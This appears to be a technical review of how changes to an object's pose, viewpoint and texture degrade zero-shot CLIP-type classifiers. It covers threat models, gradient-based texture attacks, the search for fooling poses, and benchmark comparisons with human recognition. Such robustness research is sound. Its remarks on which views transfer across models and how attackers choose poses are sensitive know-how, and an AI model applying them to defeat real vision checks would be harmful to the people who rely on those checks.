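# Adversarial changes of object pose and texture against zero-shot vision models

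## Zero-shot classification and physical changes to an object

A zero-shot image classifier labels a picture by comparing it with class names supplied by the user and choosing the best match, without any training on those particular classes. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 with the paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP came later. All five are CLIP-type models, which pair an image encoder with a text encoder and are trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors.

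Like other image classifiers, CLIP-type models can misclassify an object that lies at an odd angle, is photographed from an unusual side, or has a strange pattern on its surface. Sometimes this happens by chance, but the error is adversarial if someone searched for the angle or pattern that produces it. Most research on adversarial inputs has studied tiny changes to digital image files. Changes to the object itself are a separate problem because a person who can reach the object can make them without access to the computer that processes the photograph.

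Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two systems that answer questions about pictures, connect CLIP's unmodified image encoder to a language model. An image that misleads the encoder can therefore cause these systems to give wrong answers, in addition to causing labelling errors.

### How a CLIP-type model picks a label

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two encoders on 400 million captioned pictures, so that the vectors for a picture and its own caption ended up pointing in nearly the same direction and the vectors for mismatched pairs did not.

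To classify a picture, the user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a stool" or "a photo of a drum". The text encoder converts each prompt into a vector. The model then computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each prompt's vector, meaning the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. The highest similarity wins. A softmax function turns the similarities into probabilities, which Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, write in this form:

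$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))/T\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_j))/T\big)}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\phi$ the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder, $t_k$ the prompt for class $k$, and $K$ the number of classes. The temperature $T$, usually 0.01, controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. CLIP's temperature is a learned parameter, which OpenAI kept from falling below 0.01 during training.

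In an invented example with three labels, a photograph of a stool has a similarity of 0.27 with "stool", 0.25 with "drum" and 0.20 with "bicycle". Dividing by 0.01 gives 27, 25 and 20, and the softmax turns these into about 88%, 12% and under 0.1%. Somebody then tips the stool so that its round seat faces the camera. The similarity with "stool" drops to 0.24, the similarity with "drum" rises to 0.26, and the similarity with "bicycle" stays at 0.20. The model now returns "drum", again with a probability of about 88%.

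The temperature changes the labels' probabilities but never which label scores highest. At $T=1$ the original photograph would have scored 34%, 34% and 32%, with "stool" still narrowly ahead. At $T=0.01$ each additional 0.01 of cosine similarity multiplies the odds between two labels by about 2.7, so a gap of only 0.02 produces a confident-looking 88%. A rotation only has to close that gap to change the predicted label.

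In practice, a class often has more than one prompt. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard CLIP set-up, which combines the vectors of 80 phrasings, including "a photo of a large ..." and "a photo of a little ...".

### The list of candidate labels

A CLIP-type model can only output a label from the list it is given. If "drum" is removed from the list above, the model classifies the tipped stool as "stool" with a probability of 98%, so the attack fails even though the photograph and the similarities are unchanged. Conversely, if a wrong label with a similarity of 0.28 is added, the model misclassifies the upright stool without any physical change to it.

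Under this formula, adding wrong labels can never raise a model's accuracy. How much they lower it depends on how closely they match the images. OpenAI reported that CLIP chose the right description for 91.8% of a set of surveillance-camera images, but for only 51.1% when the list also included a close but wrong caption. In a test on photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell from 59.2% with 100 candidate names to 43.3% with 1,000. There is no known repeat of either test on a CLIP-type model from 2025 or later. The size of the drop may well differ in newer models, but their accuracy would still depend on the list because they use the same formula.

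The wording of class names also affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, CLIP's top answer was right for 64.2% of images, and the right answer was among its top five for 89.4%. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) traces much of that gap to naming. One class is called "tusker", which doesn't mention elephants, so CLIP can choose "Asian elephant" instead. CLIP also misclassified most pictures in the class "balloon", and the more specific name "hot-air balloon" often corrected this. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites the ambiguous name "maillot", which appears in two separate classes, one for a dancer's tights and one for a swimsuit. The same paper found in CLIP's published code that OpenAI had rewritten the class names for its own evaluation.

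The choice of class names and prompts affects any test of pose or texture. If rotating an elephant changes the model's label from "tusker" to "Asian elephant", that counts as one error, the same as a change to "sofa". Two studies that rotate the same objects but use different class names or prompts do not measure the same thing.

### From an object to an image

To say precisely what changes when an object turns, it helps to write the image as the output of a renderer, a program that turns a 3D object and a camera position into a picture:

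$$x = R(S, \tau, \theta, \ell, b)$$

$S$ is the object's shape, $\tau$ its texture (the colours and patterns on its surface), $\theta$ its pose (its rotation, position and apparent size relative to the camera), $\ell$ the light and $b$ the background. A real camera does the same with real objects. Notation varies between papers. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, write $R(S; P, L)$, where the object $S$ includes the texture, and the camera $P$ and light $L$ are held fixed. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026), on textures that defeat cheating software in video games, uses one symbol for camera pose, distance, lighting and background.

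A texture change replaces only $\tau$, as when someone repaints the stool without moving it. Turning the object is a pose change that replaces $\theta$. Turning the stool leaves the wall behind it the same, but the lamp now lights different parts of the stool.

A viewpoint change moves the camera instead. This also changes $\theta$, since pose is relative to the camera, but it changes $b$ too, because the camera now faces a different part of the room. The lamp stays in the same position relative to the stool but not relative to the camera. Two photographs can therefore show a stool at the same angle against different backgrounds. If accuracy falls after the camera moves, the new background may be partly responsible, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the angle has to hold the background fixed or remove it.

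### Changing the scene and changing the pixels

A pixel-bounded attack leaves all five inputs of $R$ alone and alters $x$ itself, after the camera has done its work. Schlarmann and colleagues define the result as an image $z$ that satisfies

$$\arg\max_{k}\ \cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k)) \neq y, \qquad \lVert z-x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ a small limit. With the most common way of measuring size ($p=\infty$), no colour value of any pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$. A typical limit is 4/255, or four steps on the scale from 0 to 255 on which image files record brightness, which a person will hardly notice.

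CLIP has almost no resistance to this kind of attack. Su and Balogh tested ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's original encoders, on 13 datasets. Its accuracy averaged 62.57% on unaltered images and 0.11% on images that an attacker had altered within the 4/255 limit. The encoder dates from 2021, and no comparable figure was found for a CLIP-type model released since 2025.

Researchers disagree about whether such a result reveals anything about objects. Pixel limits are simple and exact, and a researcher can use them without a theory of how images form. But the survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) argues that they do not suit security problems in which the attacker never gets access to the pixels. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) argue that pixel limits also lead people to build defences that work only against unrealistic images. They propose limiting the change in light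 or shape instead, and find that much larger changes then still look natural.

A physical change also gives the attacker far fewer values to adjust. An object's pose has six, three for rotation and three for position. A CLIP input image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000, and a pixel attacker can adjust each one separately. Tipping a stool changes thousands of pixels at once, but the attacker cannot choose how each one changes. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) reports that attacks on surface, material and lighting were harder than attacks on pixels for this reason.

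On the other hand, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that an attacker who changes an object's pose does not necessarily care whether the change is small. A person can still recognize a stool lying on its side, for example. The test of fairness is therefore whether a person could still name the object, instead of whether the change stays within $\varepsilon$. In some poses, such as a painting seen edge-on, a person could not.

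### What the attacker knows and controls

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning along these lines. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. Labelling the stool "drum" would therefore count as a success for an untargeted attack, but not for one targeting "bicycle".

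An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their control over its input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that an attacker may know every detail of a model's internals and still be able to act only on the object in front of the camera. They might be able to move the object but not mark it, or stick a printed sheet on it but not move it. A customer who photographs a parcel for an automated check also controls the camera.

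An attacker with full knowledge of the model, in what researchers call the white-box setting, can compute gradients. These show how a small change in each input would raise or lower the score of the correct label. For a texture the calculation has two factors:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \tau}=\frac{\partial C}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \tau}$$

$C$ is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, for instance the probability of the correct label. The first factor is how $C$ responds to each pixel, which is computed from the model. The second is how each pixel responds to the texture, which requires a differentiable renderer, meaning one that can compute such derivatives. Liu and colleagues built a renderer for this purpose. The attacker changes the texture slightly in the direction that reduces $C$, renders the object again and repeats.

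Other attackers can submit images and read the model's outputs but have no gradients, so they must estimate by trial which changes help the attack. This is practical for the six numbers of a pose but much harder for a detailed texture, which may have hundreds of thousands of values. An attacker without that access can compute the attack on a surrogate, a different model that is open to inspection, and hope that it transfers to the target.

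Wang and colleagues compared these attacker positions on CLIP, using 1,000 ImageNet images and attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8/255. The ViT-B/16 encoder, which scores 66.9% on ImageNet without an attack, fell to 6.7% under a single-step gradient attack and to 0% under many-step attacks. Attackers who could only query the model reduced its accuracy to about 43%, and attacks built on a surrogate model reduced it to between 63 and 65%. An attacker might lower these last two figures by making more queries or finding a surrogate closer to the target. This encoder also dates from 2021, and there is no known repeat of the comparison on newer CLIP-type models.

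### Average accuracy, worst-case accuracy and success rates

Suppose a model recognises each of 100 objects in 95 out of 100 random rotations. Its average accuracy is 95%. Suppose also that an attacker may pick the rotation. Every object has five rotations that fail, so the attacker succeeds every time and the worst-case accuracy is zero. Both numbers are correct descriptions of the same model. For $N$ objects, with $f$ the label the model returns and $x_i(\theta)$ the image of object $i$ in pose $\theta$, they are

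$$A_{\text{avg}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Pr_{\theta\sim D}\big[f(x_i(\theta))=y_i\big], \qquad A_{\text{worst}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i(\theta))=y_i\big]$$

$D$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws random poses, and $\Theta$ is the set of poses the attacker can choose. The bold 1 equals one if the label is right and zero if it is wrong. Average accuracy is the relevant measure when objects are posed at random, and worst-case accuracy when someone poses them deliberately.

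No search can try every pose, so a study reports accuracy under the worst change it found. A better search might find a worse one. The reported accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong or, for a targeted attack, assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The rate depends on which images the study counts. If a model gets 65 of 100 images right before an attack and 13 right after it, the success rate is 87% when all images count, but 80% (52 of 65) when only the images that the model first got right count. The difference can be large for zero-shot models, which often have modest accuracy before an attack.

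Xiao and colleagues used a stricter test. They rendered seven kinds of object in 72 settings each and kept only the camera positions and lights at which the classifier was always right. They then tried to make the classifier assign each image to each of the other six classes by changing the object's shape or its texture. Success rates ranged from 98.6% to 100%. Their "worst case" is the target class that was hardest to reach, not the worst view of the object, so it is not comparable to a worst-case accuracy over poses. The classifiers were DenseNet and Inception-v3, older models trained on a fixed set of ImageNet classes. No repeat of this exact test on a recent CLIP-type model has been found.

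### Simulated and photographed attacks

Nearly all searches for these attacks run in a renderer, because it can produce thousands of poses at known angles, which a photographer can't do. An attack is simulated if its success is measured on rendered images, and photographed if it has to work on a real object in front of a camera.

Renderers simplify real scenes. The one Liu and colleagues built, for example, omits shiny surfaces and light that bounces between objects, and it places every lamp far away. An attack can exploit such simplifications. *UniTexture* (2026), which studies textures that disrupt robots' vision systems, warns that an uncalibrated attack may optimise against rendering artefacts. Its remedy is to fit the light and material settings to frames of the untouched object, then freeze them before searching for a texture.

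An attack can fail even when it is only moved from one simulation to another. According to *UNDREAM* (2025), patches (printed images that cover part of an object) can fail in a simulated scene if they were designed without accounting for that scene. Xiao and colleagues had the same problem when they moved altered shapes from a simple renderer to a photorealistic one with unknown settings. They estimated the camera position from the object's outline, then the lighting from its shading. They then computed the attack with small random shifts in both estimates, so that it would still work despite errors in those estimates.

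A digitally designed texture may lose more of its effect when printed on a physical object. *Tex3D* (2026), another study of attacks on robots, attributes this loss to changes in viewpoint, lighting and the camera's own distortions, and so optimises textures over many sampled conditions at once. A pose needs no printing, and anybody can set a stool at a given angle. However, a model that fails on a rendered pose may have failed because of the angle or because the picture looked artificial. Rendering the same object upright, with the same light and background, can help separate the two. If the model gets that picture right, the artificial look alone cannot explain the failure.

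## Accuracy under ordinary changes of pose and texture

A classifier is easier to fool by rotating an object if it already fails on many random poses. Tests without an attacker measure how often it fails on them. They also compare rotation with other changes, such as a new background, which helps show whether pose is a particular weakness of CLIP-type models or one of many.

### Changing one thing at a time

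In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered 3D models from 54 classes, with 50 objects per class, in front of photographed backgrounds. They varied one factor while keeping the others at their default values, such as upright for rotation. They then ran OpenAI's original CLIP and a version trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned pictures, both zero-shot with the prompt "a photo of a ...".

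| What varied | OpenAI's CLIP (400 million pictures) | CLIP trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| Lighting colour | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Background | 23.6% | 26.8% |
| Apparent size | 18.4% | 18.2% |
| Rotation | 16.0% | 15.9% |

Rotation roughly halved the accuracy of both versions. Changing the object's size reduced it almost as much, while coloured light made little or no difference. Rotation and apparent size are both parts of an object's pose, so anyone who can move the object or the camera can make the two most damaging changes in the table. Training on five times as much data raised accuracy on the default images by 1.8 points but did not change accuracy under rotation.

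Both versions start low, at about 30%. The class names or the artificial look of the images may be partly responsible, and rotation can't lower accuracy on objects that CLIP already gets wrong when upright. Other prompts, such as "a photo of a ..., an inanimate object", gave similar accuracies of 25 to 31%. In a second experiment, which didn't depend on wording, Ibrahim and colleagues froze CLIP's image encoder and trained a single-layer classifier on its vectors, using objects at their default settings. This classifier correctly identified 72.2% of new objects at the default settings, and rotation reduced that by 42.4 points. When they fine-tuned the encoder as well, accuracy at the default settings rose to 81.9%, but the loss from rotation grew to 50.8 points, so accuracy on rotated objects was close to 30% both times. Poorly chosen class names therefore can't be the main reason why CLIP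 fails on rotated objects.

In this experiment, rotation lowered accuracy by an average of 42.0 points across all 11 models with a frozen encoder, almost exactly the drop for CLIP. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that training methods explain why rotation does so much more harm than coloured light. A simple edit to a flat picture can imitate a moved object or a coloured lamp by shifting the object sideways or changing its colour, but it cannot show the object's other side.

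They also tested whether a model that has seen some classes from many angles can recognize other classes from those angles, and found that it mostly can't. After they fine-tuned CLIP on images in which only half of the classes rotated, its accuracy on rotated objects was 63 points lower for the remaining classes. If the same holds for CLIP's original training, then many photographs of cars from every side would do little to help it recognize a rotated piece of furniture that people nearly always photograph from the front.

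### More realistic images and new textures

Researchers at Meta used a video-game engine to make more realistic test images for *PUG* (Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, 2023). One of its datasets, PUG: ImageNet, contains 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. Again, only one factor changes at a time. The texture images replace an object's normal surface with grass, sky, curtain fabric or a colour such as red, green or black. The table compares two sizes of CLIP with ResNet-50, a conventional classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs.

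| Images | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 62.9% | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Object turned on the spot (yaw) | 41.6% | 51.8% | 38.0% |
| Object tipped over (pitch) | 23.8% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| Object tipped over (roll) | 20.9% | 26.4% | 22.9% |
| Size varied | 40.1% | 50.6% | 35.7% |
| Texture varied | 34.4% | 41.1% | 27.0% |
| Background varied | 24.4% | 33.0% | 29.5% |

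The table has no row for unaltered objects in the rendered scenes because Meta's researchers did not report that result, so it doesn't show how much each factor lowered accuracy. The closest reference point is the yaw images, which include objects facing their usual way. CLIP's accuracy on tipped-over objects was half its accuracy on the yaw images or slightly more, and its accuracy on objects with a new texture was about four fifths of it.

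The smaller CLIP was 41.7% accurate when the camera moved around the object, nearly the same as when the object itself was turned. This makes sense because the background in all of these images was an open salt flat, which probably looks much the same in every direction.

Two results in *PUG* seem to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues. Background was one of the most damaging factors, and coloured light reduced the smaller CLIP's accuracy to 5.7%. But the backgrounds were 64 detailed scenes, including a junkyard, a circus and a subway. The lighting images all used an opera house instead of the salt flat, so the scene may have caused much of that loss. Neither study can give a general ranking of pose against background, because the ranking depends on which backgrounds the experimenter picks. In both studies, tipping an object over was among the most damaging changes.

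### Angles and combinations

Some rotations reduce accuracy more than others. Rotating an object within the image plane, like tilting a picture on a wall, keeps the same surfaces in view, while rotating it out of the plane hides some surfaces and reveals others. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rotated 17 rendered objects about one axis at a time and tested 38 networks, including several versions of CLIP.

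Abbas and Deny found that accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 points lower for unusual poses, which they defined as more than 10 degrees from upright. Most networks did slightly worse on out-of-plane rotations than on in-plane ones, and all were least accurate when an out-of-plane rotation reached 90 degrees. Abbas and Deny chose objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so hard objects or odd class names can't explain these losses as easily as they could in the tests above.

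Networks trained on very large datasets generally lost less accuracy, but CLIP was an exception. Unlike CLIP, the other networks in this group had been fine-tuned on the ImageNet classes. Prompts suggesting that the object was in an unusual pose improved CLIP's accuracy slightly.

Abbas and Deny also combined rotation about all three axes with a change of size. Accuracy fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

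$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{rotated and rescaled})\approx P(\text{right}\mid\text{rotated})\times P(\text{right}\mid\text{rescaled})$$

A network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 70% of rescaled ones would be right on about 56% of objects that are both rotated and rescaled. Two moderate changes can therefore reduce accuracy as much as one severe change. A person who can place the camera freely can make both changes as easily as one.

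These objects were all rendered. To test photographs, Abbas and Deny took frames from Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a collection of videos that people made by walking around everyday objects. They compared models' accuracy on these frames with their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that mostly show objects from the usual side. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower on the CO3D frames, and two versions of CLIP did about equally well on both sets. The loss was probably small because someone who films a chair while walking around it captures its back and sides but rarely its underside. CO3D is a fair sample of the pictures people take from different positions, but it doesn't cover a chair lying on its back, which a person can easily arrange.

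### Stable, unfamiliar and accidental views

An average over angles hides the fact that most views are harmless and a few are very bad. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for the bad ones by measuring how fast a model's image vector changes as the camera moves. Their instability score for a view $v$ is

$$\mathrm{ins}_f(v)=\frac{1}{|N(v,r)|}\sum_{u\in N(v,r)} d\big(f(I_v),f(I_u)\big)$$

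Here $I_v$ is the image taken from view $v$, $f$ is the model's image encoder, and $N(v,r)$ is the set of views within a distance $r$ of $v$. The cosine distance $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. The score is the average distance between a view's vector and those of its neighbours. In an invented example, the vector for one view of a stool is 0.02 and 0.04 away from the vectors for the views on either side, so the score is 0.03. A painting seen edge-on might have distances of 0.26 and 0.30 and a score of 0.28, because a small step to either side brings the picture into view.

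The score uses no labels, so a view can be stable even when the model's prediction is wrong, for example if the model confuses a stool with a drum across a range of angles.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues computed this score for nine vision models on two datasets, Amazon-Berkeley Objects (ABO) and CO3D. ABO contains 3D models of household products. They used 8,200 of these 3D models, in 103 categories, and rendered each from 72 positions in a full circle, as if it were on a turntable. They called a view unstable if its score was in the top 3% for that vision model and dataset. They chose this cut-off themselves, so it doesn't measure how common bad views are.

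They then used an algorithm to sort the unstable views into two clusters by their vectors. The tighter cluster consisted largely of accidental views, in which the camera lines up with an object so that its 3D structure disappears. The other contained what they call out-of-distribution views, which are unfamiliar and probably rare in training pictures. Their example is a mattress seen from the front, which a model can mistake for a closed laptop. They did not check how often such views occur in CLIP's training data, so "unfamiliar" is an interpretation of the cluster.

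CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed enormously between the classes of view:

| Dataset and measure | Stable | Unfamiliar | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABO, right label ranked first | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| ABO, right label in the top five | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| CO3D, right label ranked first | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |

For ABO, top-five accuracy is the more useful figure because many of the product categories overlap. CLIP's 3.0% is lower than the 4.9% expected from picking five of the 103 categories at random, so its vectors for these images must have matched other categories more closely than the right one, and fairly consistently. LLaVA-1.5, an assistant that uses CLIP's image encoder, made the same kind of mistake when it described a dresser in an accidental view as a book.

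On CO3D the losses were much smaller, and CLIP still named almost half of the accidental views correctly. This may be partly because the photographs include surroundings, which can reveal what an object is. The unstable views also differ in kind, as many of the supposedly accidental ones show an object briefly hidden by something else, and the unfamiliar ones include blurred and upside-down frames.

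The three columns cover different sets of objects, so some of the gap between them may reflect which objects each one includes. A wall painting, for example, nearly vanishes when seen edge-on, while one side table in the study had no unstable views.

The nine models mostly agreed about which views were stable. To measure agreement on the other views, Michalkiewicz and colleagues divided the number of views that two models both put in a class by the number that at least one did. The average was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unfamiliar ones. An accidental view's geometry poses the same difficulty for every model, but which views are unfamiliar depends on the model and its training pictures. An attacker who can't test the target model therefore has a better chance with an accidental view than with one that merely confuses a surrogate model.

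### When an accidental view is a fair test

A person can't name a painting from its edge alone, so it would be unreasonable to count a model's inability to do so as a failure of recognition. But an accidental view doesn't always hide an object's category. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a single layer on CLIP's vectors for ABO, and it classified 63.2% of accidental views correctly, compared with 89.6% of stable ones. The corresponding figures for SigLIP were 73.8% and 96.0%.

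The difference may arise because the vectors hold real information about the object that the match with a written class name misses. Or the trained layer may have learned a shortcut, for instance that a thin vertical strip in this catalogue is usually wall art. A zero-shot model has no chance to learn what the catalogue contains. Such shortcuts seem likely to account for at least part of the difference, though the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

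The "accidental" column may also include views that are not accidental. A human annotator labelled 1,000 accidental and 1,000 other views, and the clusters based on CLIP's vectors matched these labels only 68.8% of the time, the lowest agreement of the nine models. The annotator judged whether each view was accidental but did not try to name the object, so there is no human score to compare with CLIP's 3.0%.

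Whether accidental views belong in a test depends on its purpose. A researcher measuring how well a model perceives objects should leave out views in which people can't name the object either. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model should keep them in, because a camera in use will sometimes be in the wrong place, and a dishonest customer could misplace it deliberately. A person shown a painting edge-on would ask for another photograph, but a zero-shot classifier can't, and it may give its wrong label a high probability.

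It may be possible, however, to warn of unstable views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise them from the vector of a single image, without comparing neighbouring views. For CLIP, the classifier was right 88.5% of the time on ABO and 72.4% on CO3D.

### People and models on the same unusual poses

Accidental views are the extreme case. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) directly measured whether people could name objects in a wider range of unusual poses. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, each in 180 random rotations without a background, and ran the images through EfficientNet, the network that had performed best under rotation in Abbas and Deny's comparison.

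The images kept for each object were an upright one, a rotated one that EfficientNet classified correctly and, where possible, a rotated one that it misclassified. Although EfficientNet was the most robust network available and nobody searched for bad angles, 180 random rotations produced at least one failure for 45 of the 51 objects.

The final set had 147 images. Each question offered the correct label and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and twelve others saw it for 150 milliseconds. In both cases, a flickering pattern then interrupted further processing of the image. Afterwards they saw the same images again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average to answer. The models answered the same two-choice questions, on which random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

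| Who or what answered | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
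| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People easily recognised the rotated objects when they had enough time, so these poses are a fair test. When they saw a picture for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the image classifiers. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people need an additional mental process to recognise an object in an unusual pose, and that this process takes time. They suggest it may involve feedback between areas of the brain. The image classifiers process a picture in a single forward pass, so extra time does not improve their accuracy.

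SigLIP is the only CLIP-type model in the table. It scored 84.0%, but choosing between two labels is an easy test. A model could get that score by recognising only 68% of the objects and guessing at random on the rest. With a thousand candidate labels, SigLIP's accuracy would probably be much lower. Claude 3 Opus could fall below 50% because an answer that matched neither label counted as wrong.

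Gemini 1.5 was the exception, with scores close to those of people who had unlimited time. The reason is unclear, but Google may have trained it on more pictures of rotated objects, or it may make better use of the two labels by checking each against the picture. Ollikka and colleagues also warn that the 3D models were available online, so Gemini might have seen them during training. Rephrasing the question had a small effect on scores for the images that EfficientNet had got wrong, lowering Gemini's from 95% to 91% and raising GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. The researchers also left out a few images for which Gemini returned a safety error. Neither the wording nor the omitted images come near to explaining Gemini's lead of more than ten points over the other models.

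Every model in the table dates from 2024 or earlier, so the scores shouldn't be assumed to hold for SigLIP 2 or the multimodal assistants of 2025 and 2026. One family of assistants had already nearly closed the gap on this test in 2024, so current ones may no longer fail it.

Half of the test's rotated images had fooled a neural network, EfficientNet, so the selection might have been unfair to other networks. Ollikka and colleagues therefore reported the two halves separately. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on those it had not. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two halves, even with limited time. The selection therefore exaggerates the networks' weakness, but people still outperform them without it. The results also show that poses that fool one network tend to fool others, although nobody designed these poses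 to do so.

### Shape against texture

People and networks also made different mistakes. All five classifiers labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", presumably because its thin legs look like matches. Most people who saw it for 40 milliseconds got it right, since its overall form looks nothing like a matchstick. But people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade because of its outline, while the networks recognised the pattern on its body. Ollikka and colleagues connect these differences with a 2018 finding by Robert Geirhos and colleagues that networks tend to classify by texture and people by shape.

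The usual way to measure this tendency is a cue-conflict test. The experimenter makes images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. A model that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. Its shape bias is

$$B_{\text{shape}}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

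where the two counts are the images on which it chose the shape's class and the texture's class. All other answers drop out. Suppose a model sees 1,000 such images and gives the shape's class 420 times, the texture's class 280 times and something else 300 times. Its shape bias is 60%, although it named the shape correctly in only 42% of the images. A model could have a shape bias of 90% and still fail on most of them.

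On tests of this kind, CLIP generally shows a stronger shape bias than classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, and fine-tuning tends to weaken that bias. The results in *PUG* are broadly consistent with the first point. With new textures, the smaller CLIP's accuracy was 83% of its accuracy on objects rotated in place, compared with 71% for ResNet-50 and 56% for BiT, a classifier trained on 300 million labelled pictures. But the figure for a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels was 82%, so training on captions is not the only way to get this result, and model size and architecture may matter just as much.

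It would be wrong to conclude that CLIP-type models ignore texture. A second dataset in *PUG* contains 70 animals, each rendered with its normal surface and also covered in grass, sky or asphalt. Meta's researchers recorded how an image's vector moved when the texture changed, then compared the direction of that movement between animals. For a penguin and a cat that both change from their normal surface to grass, the comparison is

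$$\cos\big(\phi(x_{\text{grass}}^{\text{penguin}})-\phi(x_{\text{normal}}^{\text{penguin}}),\ \phi(x_{\text{grass}}^{\text{cat}})-\phi(x_{\text{normal}}^{\text{cat}})\big)$$

with $\phi$ again the image encoder. A value of 1 would mean that grass moves both animals in exactly the same direction. Across nine vision-language models, five of them versions of CLIP, the average was 0.78 for changes of background but only 0.15 for changes of texture. The effect of a texture thus depends heavily on the object that wears it. This might make it harder to design one texture that misleads a model on every object, although a deliberate search could still find directions that four everyday surfaces don't reveal.

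Adding "textured with grass" to a caption also moved its vector in a direction almost unrelated to the movement of the image's vector, with an average cosine of 0.07 between the two. In a related test, models had to choose between a correct caption for two coloured animals, such as a blue elephant with a red camel, and one with the colours swapped. They were right 52 to 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. Mentioning an odd surface in the prompt is therefore unlikely to be a reliable remedy.

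### What shape bias predicts about texture attacks

A strong shape bias should help a model recognize an object with an unusual but natural surface, like a stool covered in grass. It helps less with rotation, which changes the outline the model relies on. CLIP's results on the *PUG* images fit this pattern, as it handled new textures better than objects tipped over.

The measure is much less informative about textures designed to cause errors. Cue-conflict images use textures from real classes, whereas an attacker can adjust every point of the surface and need not make it look like anything recognizable. A model may label a cat with elephant-skin texture as a cat and still misclassify an object covered in a pattern computed from the model's own gradients. Xiao and colleagues' textures almost always worked, but only against conventional classifiers, so their result doesn't show how much a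 stronger shape bias would protect a model.

A single score can also hide that a model relies on surface appearance for particular classes. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, trained three classifiers to tell cats from dogs. The first was trained on ordinary photographs, the second on only dark cats and light dogs, and the third on only light cats and dark dogs. The second was right 93.9% of the time on new dark cats and light dogs, but 45.8% of the time on light cats and dark dogs. The first scored about 90% on both.

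They then used an image-editing model to darken the coat of a single animal step by step. Both colour-trained classifiers changed their predictions along the way, while the ordinary classifier kept its prediction even though its score for the wrong class rose. Editing the background changed none of the predictions. These were small classifiers trained on deliberately skewed data, and CLIP's training pictures are far more varied. Still, captioned photographs from the web contain many real associations between objects and surfaces, such as fire engines and red paint. An attacker who wants to repaint an object would learn more from testing colours on that object than from the model's overall shape bias.

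## Searching for a pose or viewpoint that fools the model

Random rotation produces a failure only as often as failures occur. Someone who wants a model to mislabel one particular object can do better by searching. They make a picture of the object in some pose, check how the model scores it, pick a more promising pose and repeat. In the notation used above, the attacker wants

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \mathcal L\big(f(R(S,\tau,\theta,\ell,b)),\,y\big)$$

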